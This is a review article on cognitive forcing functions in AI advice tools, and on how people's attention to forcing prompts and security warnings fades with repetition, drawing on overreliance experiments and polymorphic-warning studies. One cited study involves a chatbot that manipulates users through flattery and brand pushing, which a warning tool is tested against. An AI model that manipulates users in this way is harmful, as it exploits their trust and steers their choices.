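# How the effect of cognitive forcing fades with repeated use

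## What cognitive forcing is and why its effect may fade

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a decision that interrupts quick acceptance and requires the person to think before going on. The idea comes from medicine, where diagnostic errors often arise from bias or badly combined information even when the doctor has the necessary knowledge. To prevent these errors, clinicians adopted checklists, diagnostic time-outs and the practice of explicitly ruling out an alternative. Designers of software that gives advice have borrowed the idea to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. For example, a program can hold back its suggestion until the user has committed to her own answer.

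Friction is the wider term, covering any added effort, delay or question between a person and an action, whether or not it makes the person think. A confirmation box that people dismiss unread is only friction, and a forcing step can decay into the same thing. For example, hospital software might propose treatments and ask a clinician to confirm them 40 times a day. In her first week she may well stop and check. After 20 working days she will have answered the same question 800 times, and she will probably give the 800th prompt less attention than the first.

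### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced cognitive forcing as a way to design AI interfaces. Other researchers had already asked people to decide before seeing an algorithm's answer, or had delayed the answer, often without calling it cognitive forcing. The poor record of explanations prompted the experiment. Designers had hoped that people would read an AI's reasons and spot the bad ones, but Buçinca and colleagues argued that people mostly don't, because it takes effort. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

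The team recruited participants on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and showed them pictures of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them with figures for carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. In the rest, it missed the obvious ingredient and suggested replacing one that had few carbohydrates, an error participants had a fair chance of catching if they looked closely at the picture.

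The experiment tested three forcing designs. In "on demand", the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked for it. In "update", participants made the decision alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In "wait", participants were told for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately or had no AI. One version of the immediate display also showed the AI's confidence as a number whenever it was low.

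When the AI was wrong, people who saw ordinary explanations followed it to the wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who used forcing. Forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% that people reached on the same questions without AI. For the full decision, which included both the ingredient and its replacement, overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, but this difference was not significant. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing did not improve performance. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting half a minute.

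On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their ratings of trust and preference did not differ significantly. The correlations do support the usual summary that people disliked the designs that worked, since people did best against wrong suggestions in the conditions they trusted and liked least. This trade-off also varied with need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among high scorers, overreliance on the ingredient choice fell from 77% to 57%, and they trusted and liked forcing less than ordinary explanations. Among low scorers, the fall from 50% to 37% was not significant. Dislike matters later because it gives people a reason to look for a shortcut, which they have little time to find in a short experiment.

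The study by Buçinca and colleagues took participants 15 minutes on average. Each of the 199 participants analysed used two designs, answering 13 questions with each. The first question in each set was practice, and three of the AI's suggestions per design were wrong. A clinician using such a system at work could see 13 prompts in her first morning. Buçinca and colleagues proposed using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it was likely to change the outcome, because users might otherwise resist it. This would also reduce repetition. Few studies of AI advice run for more than one session.

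### Single-session tests since then

An effect must exist before it can fade, and later experiments disagree on whether forcing has one.

The most favorable evidence for cognitive forcing comes from *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025). It used partial explanations as the forcing step, leaving users to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with a suggestion that had no explanation, but they did not do as well as showing the complete solution. This is some evidence against the theory that cognitive forcing helps by making people work.

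Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing in AI-assisted writing, where a model often presents a plan of its steps along with the draft. Over about an hour, 214 participants reviewed five plans and drafts, three of them with a planted error. One group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another had to name the most critical step and think through what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and significantly higher with the what-if question, which produced the most. No forcing group differed significantly from the control group in these pairwise comparisons. The safer reading is that the choice of question matters and that a badly chosen one may do nothing, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question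 reduced overreliance. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful.

Forcing has not shown a benefit in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser companion that watches a chat with an AI and warns the user of manipulation, such as flattery or a push towards one brand. Without any warning, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the result with no warning or with the plain warning. The experiment had only 150 people across five groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It gives a reason not to assume that forcing helps, but only weak evidence that the written response does harm.

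The result closest to the clinician's situation is also negative. Vejandla and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2026) tested three forcing interventions on judgments of violence risk in psychiatry, with 373 participants. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary of the study, none reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, and they failed most markedly among people with a low need for cognition.

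Anyone who studies fading therefore needs to measure the effect in the first days of use, in the same task and with the same staff. A hospital that first measures its confirmation prompt after six months and finds that it catches nothing cannot tell whether the effect wore off or was never there. A figure from an experiment about meals cannot replace that early measurement.

### Five causes of fading

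Suppose the hospital has that measurement, and the prompt worked at first. The clinician caught most of the wrong suggestions in week one but catches far fewer in week ten. At least five processes could explain the decline, and they respond differently to a night's rest, a change in how the prompt looks, and an improvement in its accuracy.

Accuracy here can mean how often the AI is right or how well the prompts are targeted. If the AI improves, fewer prompts accompany a wrong suggestion, so each one is less worth reading. A better-targeted prompt is the equivalent of a more accurate alert. For example, the hospital could keep 40 prompts a day but move them to cases where the suggestion is more often wrong, then measure the share of wrong suggestions that the clinician catches.

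**Habituation** is the weakening of a response to a stimulus, caused by repetition of the stimulus. The review *Habituation to pain* quotes the formal definition, which Rankin and colleagues revised in 2009, as "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation". The definition excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. An animal can habituate without having an opinion about the stimulus. Biologists study habituation in creatures as simple as mealworm pupae, where its likely function is to avoid wasting energy on useless responses.

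Its properties are specific enough to test. The response falls towards a floor, and *Learning in Plants* describes the fall as a negative exponential function of the number of presentations. The formula is R(n) = A + (R₀ − A)·e^(−kn), where R₀ is the initial response, A is the floor and k sets the speed of the fall. Most of the loss therefore comes early. With an illustrative k of 0.05, just under half of the total loss would occur within the first 13 prompts, and 86% within the clinician's first day.

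If the stimulus then stops for a while, the response partly returns, which is called recovery. But after several rounds of repetition and rest, the decline becomes faster or deeper. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* explains that with daily sessions, the response should drop faster within the fifth day than within the first. The decline is also faster when stimuli are frequent or weak, so a small grey box that appears every twelve minutes is close to ideal for producing habituation.

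Habituation also generalizes to stimuli that resemble the original. A clinician who has learned to ignore one hospital dialog will pay somewhat less attention to others in the same style. A prompt that looks different enough should draw a renewed response. This differs from dishabituation, in which a strong new stimulus revives the response to the old one. Both effects fade if the new stimulus keeps recurring. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can stay tied to the setting in which it developed, so the clinician might notice the familiar prompt again on an unfamiliar ward.

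If habituation is the cause, she will be somewhat more attentive each morning, but the benefit will wear off sooner as the weeks pass. A redesigned prompt will revive her attention for a time, roughly in proportion to how different it looks. Targeting the prompts better without making them less frequent will not help, because repetition caused the decline.

**Learned click-through** is a practised movement that dismisses a dialog without a decision. The clinician's hand goes to the button in the lower right corner as soon as the box appears. Sleep does not undo a motor skill, so on this account she will dismiss dialogs as readily the next morning as she did the evening before. Moving the button or asking for a different action will help until she learns the new movement, but changing only the colours will not. Better-aimed prompts will not help either if she dismisses them before reading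 them.

In **learned distrust**, the clinician has at least partly concluded that the prompts are rarely worth her attention. They have nearly always accompanied sensible suggestions, so checking has nearly always wasted her time, and she now pays them less attention. This may be quite reasonable given what she has seen. A night's sleep doesn't change her belief, and neither does a new look, unless she takes the redesign for a new and better system, in which case she may give it a trial period. Showing the prompts mainly when a suggestion is likely to be wrong should bring her attention back, but this may take a long time because someone who has stopped reading the prompts gets little evidence that they have improved. A colleague's report of a near miss could do more to restore her attention than a month of better-targeted prompts.

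**Fatigue** is a decline caused by workload or time on task. It should clear up overnight, or nearly so, and return during the next shift. It depends on how hard the day has been, not on how many prompts the clinician has seen, so after ten hours on a full ward she would be careless even with the first prompt from a new system. Changing how the prompts look may briefly restore her attention, and targeting them better does little unless it also reduces her workload. The term is confusing because people now use "alert fatigue" for any decline in attention to alerts. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 study of the roles that people assign to language models, mentions alert fatigue among physicians as an example of forcing functions worsening automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Few of the physicians given that label need be fatigued in the strict sense.

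**Gaming** means completing a required step with the least effort while avoiding the thought it was meant to cause. Unlike in click-through, the clinician knows she is doing it. Every forcing design described so far can be gamed. A clinician who must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can enter anything and correct it afterwards, and one who must wait 30 seconds can read her messages. In the assumptions condition of Ghosh and colleagues, participants could meet the requirement by choosing a multiple-choice option for a single step of the plan, and no option counted as wrong. A break from the forcing step won't stop gaming, because the shortcut still saves time every day. Changing how the step looks won't stop it either, but changing what the step accepts will, until she finds another shortcut. Better targeting may help if she games the step because it seems pointless, once she notices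 the improvement, but it won't help if she does it because patients are waiting.

| Cause | After a night's rest | After a change of appearance | After prompts become better aimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Partial recovery, shorter-lived as days go by | Renewed response if the change is large, then decline | No change by itself |
| Learned click-through | No recovery | None from colour or wording; some if the required movement changes | No change while she dismisses prompts unread |
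| Learned distrust | No recovery | Little, unless she believes the system is new | Recovery, often slow |
| Fatigue | Full or nearly full recovery | Brief at most | Little, unless her workload falls |
| Gaming | No recovery | None, unless the step accepts different input | Depends on why she games it |

### Why a falling response rate does not identify the cause

Most systems record how often people reject or change the suggestion, which is a much cruder measure than any of these. Suppose that in the first month the AI is wrong in 4 of the clinician's 40 cases a day and she rejects all 4. By the sixth month she rejects 1 a day. If a software update has cut the errors to 1 in 40, she is as vigilant as before. If the AI still makes 4 errors a day, she is missing 3 of them. The log of her rejections is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing independently which suggestions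 were wrong.

Response times are also hard to interpret. A clinician who spends 12 seconds on a prompt in January and 3 seconds in June may have stopped thinking, or she may have learned what to look for. Buçinca and colleagues point out that fast pattern matching, built on long experience, is part of what makes someone an expert.

Even when everyone accepts that a decline is real, several causes can produce the same shape. Habituation produces an exponential curve, but a group average can follow the same curve even if no individual declines gradually. Suppose each clinician in a hospital reads every prompt carefully until deciding that the prompts are useless, and then never reads one again. If the chance of reaching that decision is 5% at each prompt, the share still reading after n prompts is 0.95ⁿ. This is the same exponential curve, with k at about 0.05, but it is caused entirely by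 distrust.

Users can game a cognitive forcing step without lowering its completion rate. A clinician who must type a reason for every confirmation may come to type only "ok" or paste the same phrase each time. Completion will stay at 100%, so only someone who reads the entries will notice the change.

The causes also reinforce one another. Habituation makes a prompt easy to ignore, repeatedly ignoring it makes dismissing it automatic, and a clinician who distrusts the prompts has good reason to game them. By week ten, several causes are probably at work in the same person, and a hospital can hope to learn at most which one accounts for most of the lost effect.

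Telling these explanations apart takes interventions, because some of the rows in the table overlap. Better performance in the morning, for example, fits both habituation and fatigue. One can separate them by comparing Friday with Monday, since habituation should steepen over the week, or by looking at heavy shifts that happened to contain few prompts, where fatigue should show and habituation should not. If a redesign changes the colours and moves the button at the same time, its results can't distinguish habituation from click-through, so the two changes have to be made separately. Researchers who study security warnings have even used brain scans to observe the response itself and not just the click that follows it.

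## Security warnings followed for five days and for three weeks

Most of the brain-scan research comes from a group at Brigham Young University. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reported the group's two longest experiments, one following attention over five days and the other following behaviour over three weeks. Both compared static warnings, which always look the same, with polymorphic warnings, which look different each time they appear. If people ignore a warning because they have habituated to its look, changing the look should keep them paying attention for longer. Earlier experiments lasted a single session, so they could not show whether attention recovers overnight or whether people soon learn to ignore the changes too.

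### The first scans

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later showings. They measured this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. People habituated less to polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, both in the scanner and in an experiment that used mouse cursor movements as a stand-in for attention. A later journal article on this work, *From Warning to Wallpaper*, reports samples of 25 people in the scanner and 80 on their own computers.

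The team had designed 12 variations and used the scans to pick the four that held attention best. These added a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turned the background red, made the warning jiggle as it appeared, or made it zoom in. The five-day study used the same four.

### Five days in the scanner

Fifteen people aged 19 to 29 each spent half an hour in a scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each person saw 40 security warnings, such as browser alerts about malware. A random 20 were static and looked the same every time, while the other 20 were polymorphic and appeared in four variations, each shown once a day. Every warning appeared for three seconds, four times a day, for a total of 20 times over the five days. The participants' only task was to rate how severe each warning was, which kept them engaged.

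Fatigue could be mistaken for habituation, because tired people also look less and a warning's fourth showing comes later than its first, even in a random sequence. The researchers therefore mixed in 20 new pictures of ordinary software each day. Fatigue should weaken responses to all pictures, including new ones, while habituation should weaken responses only to repeated ones. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports this check in a later single-session scan of 22 people. Fatigue alone cannot explain the results, because new pictures produced more activity than the last showing of repeated ones in every region that changed with repetition, except for warnings in one part of the right insula.

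In the five-day study, activity in the visual areas on both sides of the brain fell with repetition within each session. The clearest decline from one day to the next was in the left and right insula, a region that other research links to the anticipation of bad events. Participants also made fewer fixations, which are moments when the eye rests on one spot. The average number per warning fell 19% over the five days, from 9.1 on the first day to 8.1 on the second and third, 7.7 on the fourth and about 7.4 on the fifth. More than half of this fall came between the first day and the second, but the later declines were uneven, so the daily averages do not follow a clear exponential curve.

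Participants' attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight. In the study's model, each repeat of a warning within a day reduced fixations by about 0.25, or roughly 0.76 over three repeats. By the first showing on the next day, participants had regained an average of 0.37 fixations, about half of the loss. The rest carried over, so attention kept declining through the week.

Habituation theory also predicts that recovery will shrink over the days, but the evidence for this is mixed. The scans showed significant recovery in nearly every relevant area on days two to four and in none on day five, but a direct test for a downward trend was not significant. Vance and colleagues count the eye-tracking data as support, but the statistic they give for the number of fixations (χ² = 2.64 with one degree of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about .10 on the usual two-sided test. The time people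 spent looking at the warnings gives firmer support (χ² = 9.77, p ≈ .002).

Polymorphic warnings lost attention more slowly than static ones. Within a day, people fixated on a static warning about 0.31 fewer times with each further showing, and on a polymorphic one about 0.20 fewer times. Across all 20 showings in the week, the declines per showing were 0.115 and 0.091, so polymorphism slowed the week's decline by about a fifth. Vance and colleagues call the reduction in habituation substantial, which seems too strong for the eye movements. The advantage is also less certain when measured by time spent looking instead of the number of fixations (two-sided p-values of about .09 within a day and .07 across days). In the scans, the two kinds of warning diverged across days in only two regions (p = .02 and .03), and the researchers had selected regions using a fairly lenient threshold.

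All these figures compare rates of decline, not levels. People made fewer fixations on polymorphic warnings from the start, because they could not fixate properly on a warning while it jiggled, so the researchers adjusted both kinds of warning to the same starting point.

The team had expected attention to recover more overnight for polymorphic warnings, reasoning that people would form a less stable memory of something that kept changing and would forget it sooner. Neither the scans nor the eye movements showed this difference. Perhaps attention to the polymorphic warnings had fallen less during the day and so had less to regain. Rest and a changing appearance both helped, but there is no sign that either increased the other's effect.

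Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) had already reported these scans in a conference paper, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?* They argued that a designer needs only a few simple variations, since four were enough to maintain the advantage all week. By the end of the week, each participant had seen every variation 100 times. But the participants were lying on their backs looking at 260 pictures a day, and their actions had no consequences. The researchers acknowledged that paying attention to a warning is necessary for a secure response but does not guarantee one.

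### Three weeks in an app store

To measure behaviour, the team built an app store for Android phones and recruited 134 students, who received course credit and up to $40. The team told the students that it had no connection to the store. Each weekday for three weeks, the students went to a new category of ten little-known apps, installed three on their own phones and ranked them.

Pressing "Download" brought up a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. Most permissions were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but four were dangerous: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting her photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling her browsing data. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested one of these four, had tested them on the list with a short quiz, and had warned that they could lose their course credit if they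 reviewed too many dangerous apps. Adherence meant cancelling the installation when one of the four appeared.

At least one of the first three apps a student chose each day had a risky permission, and every app after that had a 50% chance of having one. On average, students saw 4.74 warnings a day, or about 71 over the 15 days, about 26 of them risky. The analysis covered the 102 students who took part on at least seven days, 55 with static warnings and 47 with polymorphic ones.

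The team made 16 versions of the warning for the polymorphic group. Half were animated and flashed, flipped, pulsed, swung, stretched like a rubber band or moved into view. Each student saw four versions at a time, in random order, and got a new set of four every four days. With about 19 warnings in four days, a student would have seen each version roughly five times before the next set replaced it. The team did not introduce new sets every Monday because it could not then have told whether a rise in adherence came from the new versions or from the weekend without warnings.

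Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% in the static group and 76% in the polymorphic group. This difference was significant (p < .01) and proportionally larger than any in the eye-tracking data. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, since the students saw more versions of the warning, regularly got new ones, and received far fewer warnings each day.

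### The decline as a formula

Vance and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the 2,695 risky warnings. If p is the probability that a student refuses a risky app, the odds of refusal are p/(1 − p), and the model estimates the natural logarithm of those odds, called the log-odds L. The log-odds convert back to a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

For a student with static warnings, the main part of the model is

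L = 2.082 − 0.027n

where n is the number of warnings she has seen so far, safe ones included. For a student with polymorphic warnings, the model adds 0.238 to the starting value and 0.015 to the slope:

L = 2.320 − 0.012n

After 71 warnings, the static formula gives 2.082 − 1.917 = 0.165, which corresponds to a probability of 54%. The polymorphic formula gives 2.320 − 0.852 = 1.468, or 81%.

| Warnings seen | Static | Polymorphic |
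|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 91% |
| 24 (about one week) | 81% | 88% |
| 47 (about two weeks) | 69% | 85% |
| 71 (about three weeks) | 54% | 81% |
| Observed after three weeks | 55% | 76% |

At these slopes, the odds of refusal halve after about 26 static warnings, or five and a half days at the students' rate, and after about 58 polymorphic warnings, or 12 days.

The static prediction is almost exact, but the polymorphic one is five points too high. Most of that gap probably arises because the formula describes a student of average caution. The full model also lets students differ, and the measures of fit that Vance and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 in log-odds. After 71 polymorphic warnings, a student one standard deviation more cautious than average would refuse 93% of risky apps, and a student one standard deviation less cautious would refuse 58%. The average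 of the two is 76%, not 81%. The same correction barely changes the static figure because it is close to 50%. The 0.238 is also very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.334, and leaving it out lowers the polymorphic prediction to 77%.

The shortened formula also omits recovery. The full model adds 0.787 for a warning that comes after a break of a day or more, which multiplies the odds of refusal by 2.2. At the end of the three weeks, that would raise the chance of refusal for a student with static warnings from 54% to about 72% for that warning. Three smaller terms allow the recovery to change over time and to differ between the groups, but none was significant.

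Extrapolating the formula to hundreds of warnings would be a mistake because the formula has no floor, whereas a habituated response should level off somewhere. It predicts under 4% adherence to static warnings after 200 showings. For polymorphic warnings, it predicts that adherence would fall to 54% after about 180 warnings, or 38 weekdays. That may be too pessimistic if there is a floor, or too optimistic if the designers run out of new versions. The students were already on their last set of four when the experiment ended. The clinician who confirms 40 treatments a day would see her 71st prompt on her second day, so even three weeks of data from students cover very little of her exposure.

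The number of warnings each student saw also depended partly on her own behaviour. A student who installed the first three apps she clicked on each day, whatever the warnings said, saw only 45 warnings in 15 days, while a careful student who kept refusing saw many more. The data on later warnings therefore come disproportionately from careful students. The model allows for lasting differences between students, which should remove much of this bias but perhaps not all of it.

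### What could be wrong with the result

The evidence for the decline is strong, since its coefficient is nearly nine times its standard error. The evidence that polymorphic warnings slowed the decline is also fairly strong (two-sided p of about .003), but the size of this effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.015 runs from about 0.005 to 0.025, so polymorphic warnings may have slowed the decline only slightly or almost stopped it.

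The evidence for recovery is much weaker in this experiment. Vance and colleagues report p < .05 for its z-value of 1.900, but that holds only for a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that a break makes adherence worse. On a two-sided test, p is about .06. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, and the five-day study's result is in the same direction. But the interval for the 0.787 estimate runs from just below zero to about 1.6, so the true benefit of a break could be anything from nothing to a fivefold increase in the odds. The students also did not recover more with polymorphic warnings than with static ones, although the estimate of that difference is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

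Dropout is a more difficult problem. Of the 134 students who started, 32 (24%) did not continue beyond the first seven days, and the paper does not report which group they had been in. If each group started with 67 students, 12 left the static group and 20 left the polymorphic one, possibly because the moving warnings annoyed them. But random assignment could just as well have produced uneven groups at the start. In the worst case, eight extra students left the polymorphic group and none of them would have refused a single risky app by the end. Adding them back would lower that group's final adherence from 76% to about 65%, still above the static group's 55%. Dropout could therefore explain part of the advantage but is unlikely to explain all of it.

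Learned distrust is another possible explanation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed risky apps, so they had some reason to conclude that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that it applied equally to both groups, yet adherence stayed much higher in the polymorphic one. If distrust alone had caused the decline, a change of appearance should have made little difference. But distrust could still have caused the polymorphic group's 11-point drop, or contributed to the decline in the static group. In a survey at the end, students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7, so they had not come to see those permissions as harmless. Fatigue in the strict sense is unlikely at five warnings a day, but after three weeks of installing apps they had not asked for, some students had surely lost interest.

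The experiments also don't establish why the polymorphic warnings worked. Many of the versions were more striking than the static warning as well as different from one another, and people habituate more slowly to strong stimuli than to weak ones. Neither experiment included a group that always saw the same flashing or swinging warning, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from change and how much from conspicuousness. Animation may also have briefly delayed a practised tap, in which case the polymorphic warnings were countering learned click-through as well as habituation. And because no group of students kept the same four versions throughout, nobody knows whether regularly adding new ones mattered.

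### Research since 2018

Kirwan and colleagues confirmed the decline in brain activity, using a stricter statistical threshold than in the five-day study. In one session, their 22 participants saw 20 warnings and 20 pictures of ordinary software six times each. Activity in the visual areas kept falling in a roughly straight line through all six showings, so the decline did not stop after the steep early drop. In the regions that responded more to warnings, activity fell about as fast for warnings as for ordinary software, which suggests that a warning's unpleasant meaning does little to slow the decline. Activity rose in a network of regions that becomes more active when people's minds wander. But the study came from the same research group and did not include polymorphic warnings.

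No independent team appears to have repeated the three-week experiment. According to *APOLLO* (2024), a paper on a tool that detects phishing emails and explains them to users, no phishing warning in a browser or email program was known to change its appearance in this way. There are therefore no data on how millions of ordinary users would respond to such warnings over a year. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on why people fall for phishing, expects polymorphic warnings to lose their effect eventually. This has not been measured, but the students' 11-point loss in three weeks makes it plausible.

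In 2017 Vance and colleagues recommended getting rid of routine security alerts and reserving polymorphic designs for important messages, rather than relying on variation alone. Their *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) examines the habituation that carries over from everyday notifications to warnings.

### Attention and thought

Changing a warning's appearance can make someone look again, and in the app store, looking was nearly enough to get the right answer. The students had learned a list of four forbidden permissions, so one who noticed "Delete your photos" on the screen knew what to do without further reasoning. Falling adherence therefore meant mostly that students had stopped reading the permissions on the screen, or had read them and installed the app anyway. A warning that got students to read could help a great deal with those who had stopped.

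The clinician with 40 treatment suggestions would probably notice her confirmation prompt more often if it turned red one day and swung into view the next. But the prompt does not contain the answer. To catch a wrong suggestion, she has to recall the patient's other drugs, look up a test result or think about whether the diagnosis fits. She might notice that the prompt looks new and still press "Confirm". The 21-point advantage in the app store is an estimate of the benefit of renewed attention when people already know what to look for. The benefit should be smaller when people still have to work out the answer after noticing the prompt.

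People can also make good decisions while paying little attention. Vance and colleagues point out that a person may glance at a familiar warning, recognise it and refuse at once because she decided long ago how to respond. Her eye movements would show strong habituation even though her behaviour was perfect. The app store results are therefore better evidence than the scanner results of whether a warning still works, and a fall in fixations is not by itself a reason for alarm.

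The distinction matters even more for a cognitive forcing function, because its purpose is to make people think. Under polymorphism, a person still dismisses the dialog with a single tap. Other designers have changed the action that a dialog requires, so that people cannot get past it without dealing with what it says.

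## Dialogs that demand an action before the user can continue

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested dialogs that disable the risky button until the user interacts with the most important line of text. In the "swipe" design, the user has to move the mouse across the line from left to right. In the "type" design, the user has to retype the line in a box that does not accept pasted text. Other designs only make the user wait. In one, a yellow highlight travels from the button to the line, and the button stays disabled for five seconds. In another, the line disappears and fades back in letter by letter. The mildest design prints the line in yellow on black, like a warning label, and leaves the button enabled. The user can always cancel without doing any of this.

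Requiring the user to swipe over a sentence or type it comes closest to cognitive forcing, but she can do either without thinking about what it says.

### First encounters

The team first tested the designs on people who had never seen them, recruiting workers on Amazon's job marketplace to review online games. Of these workers, 2,277 reached a site that seemed to need Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. A dialog that looked like part of Windows asked for permission to install it. About half of the participants saw the publisher's name misspelled as "Miicr0s0ft".

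With the ordinary dialog, 61% of the people who saw the misspelled publisher name installed the software. The figure was 36% with swiping and 32% with typing. Yellow on black did nearly as well, at 39%. Installations from the correctly spelled publisher changed much less, from 63% with the ordinary dialog to 56% with swiping and 60% with typing. After allowing for that change, the benefit of typing was statistically significant (p = .02), but that of swiping was not (p = .11).

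The typing group also shows that people can read a name without thinking about it. Of the 31 people who typed the misspelled name and installed the software anyway, 23 could pick the name out of a list afterwards, so they had read it before going ahead. In pilot tests, people who read the name and still installed the software often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

A longer wait did not make people better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones either. In a second experiment with 573 people, the dialog asked for permission to read either one harmless website cookie or every file on the computer. Increasing the wait from five to ten seconds lowered acceptance of the dangerous request from 27% to 19% and of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. The groups had only about 35 people each, so these differences are imprecise.

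### Noticing a change after many repetitions

For the third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues dropped the security context and asked people to answer as many copies of one dialog as they could in five minutes. A status line counted the dialogs dismissed. The "No" button was disabled at first, so people could only answer "Yes". After about 150 seconds, the "No" button became active and the status line changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early". The researchers measured how many people pressed "No" the first time this message appeared. Of the 878 people recruited, 872 finished, with just under 100 in each of nine groups.

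| Design | Dialogs before the change (median) | Seconds on the first dialog | Seconds on the last before the change | Noticed the change at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 14% |
| Ordinary, changed after 22 dialogs | 22 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Yellow on black | 50 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15% |
| Yellow on black, changed after 22 dialogs | 22 | 11.3 | 1.1 | 20% |
| Moving highlight and delay | 15 | 14.8 | 7.5 | 59% |
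| Moving highlight and fading text | 15 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 56% |
| Moving highlight and swipe | 18 | 29.7 | 4.5 | 44% |
| Swipe | 17 | 37.0 | 5.1 | 58% |
| Type | 6 | 57.9 | 15.9 | 74% |

People shown the ordinary dialog went from spending ten seconds on each one to about one second, and most then clicked straight past an offer to stop work early. This learned click-through developed quickly, since people who had seen 22 dialogs did no better than people who had seen 54. The yellow-on-black design had worked on people who had not seen it before, but it was almost useless once people had practised dismissing it.

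The results do not prove that the practised movement was the cause. People had good reason to stop reading the status line because it had contained nothing useful, and this is closer to learned distrust than to a practised movement. The researchers also point out that people annoyed by the slower designs had more reason to try "No" when it became available. Some of them may have noticed the button but not the text.

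The groups also differed in how much practice they had, because typing was so slow that those who had to type had seen a median of only six dialogs when the message changed. Typing may force people to read, or six repetitions may be too few to make them careless.

### The same test after 1, 3 and 20 dialogs

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, removed this ambiguity by fixing the number of dialogs. The message changed after 1, 3 or 20 dialogs, or after 150 seconds. Without any special design, the share of people who noticed the change fell to a third as repetition increased. It also fell with some of the special designs, but not with swiping or typing, the two that made people interact with the changed line itself.

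Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the 1-, 3- and 20-dialog conditions using the original software, with 570 people in the ordinary and swipe groups. The percentages below come from the counts they list for both experiments.

| Dialogs before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
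| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the 2014 experiment, repetition did not seem to make swiping less effective. In the 2019 experiment, swiping lost a third of its effect after 20 repetitions, but was still more than twice as effective as the ordinary dialog. The odds of noticing fell by similar proportions in 2019, 56% with the ordinary dialog and 52% with swiping. Chance could explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Simply adding their counts together gives a fall in the share who noticed from 38% to 18% with the ordinary dialog and from 56% to 47% with swiping. The best guess is that swiping slows the decline without stopping it.

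Swiping also became quick with practice. After 20 dialogs, the median swipe took 3.9 seconds in 2014 and 4.7 in 2019, both 2.7 seconds longer than the ordinary dialog. The clinician with 40 prompts a day would lose under two minutes to swiping. Typing took about 15 seconds longer than the ordinary dialog in the 2013 experiment, so she would lose ten minutes a day to it. Busse and colleagues note that response times for typing did not improve with practice in 2014. Many participants found typing annoying.

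The speed of the swipe is both an advantage and a concern. A person who needs 37 seconds for her first swipe and five for her seventeenth has learned a movement that she can make while looking elsewhere. Swiping may therefore become as automatic as the click it replaces, which would explain the decline in 2019.

Typing is harder to do without reading, but only if the text changes. The status line in these experiments spelled out a new number every time, so nobody could type it from memory. If a hospital asked the clinician to type "I confirm this treatment", she would soon do it without looking. Asking for the name and dose of the drug would at least make her read them, but she could still copy a wrong dose exactly as written, just as people copied "Miicr0s0ft".

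### Breaking the practised click

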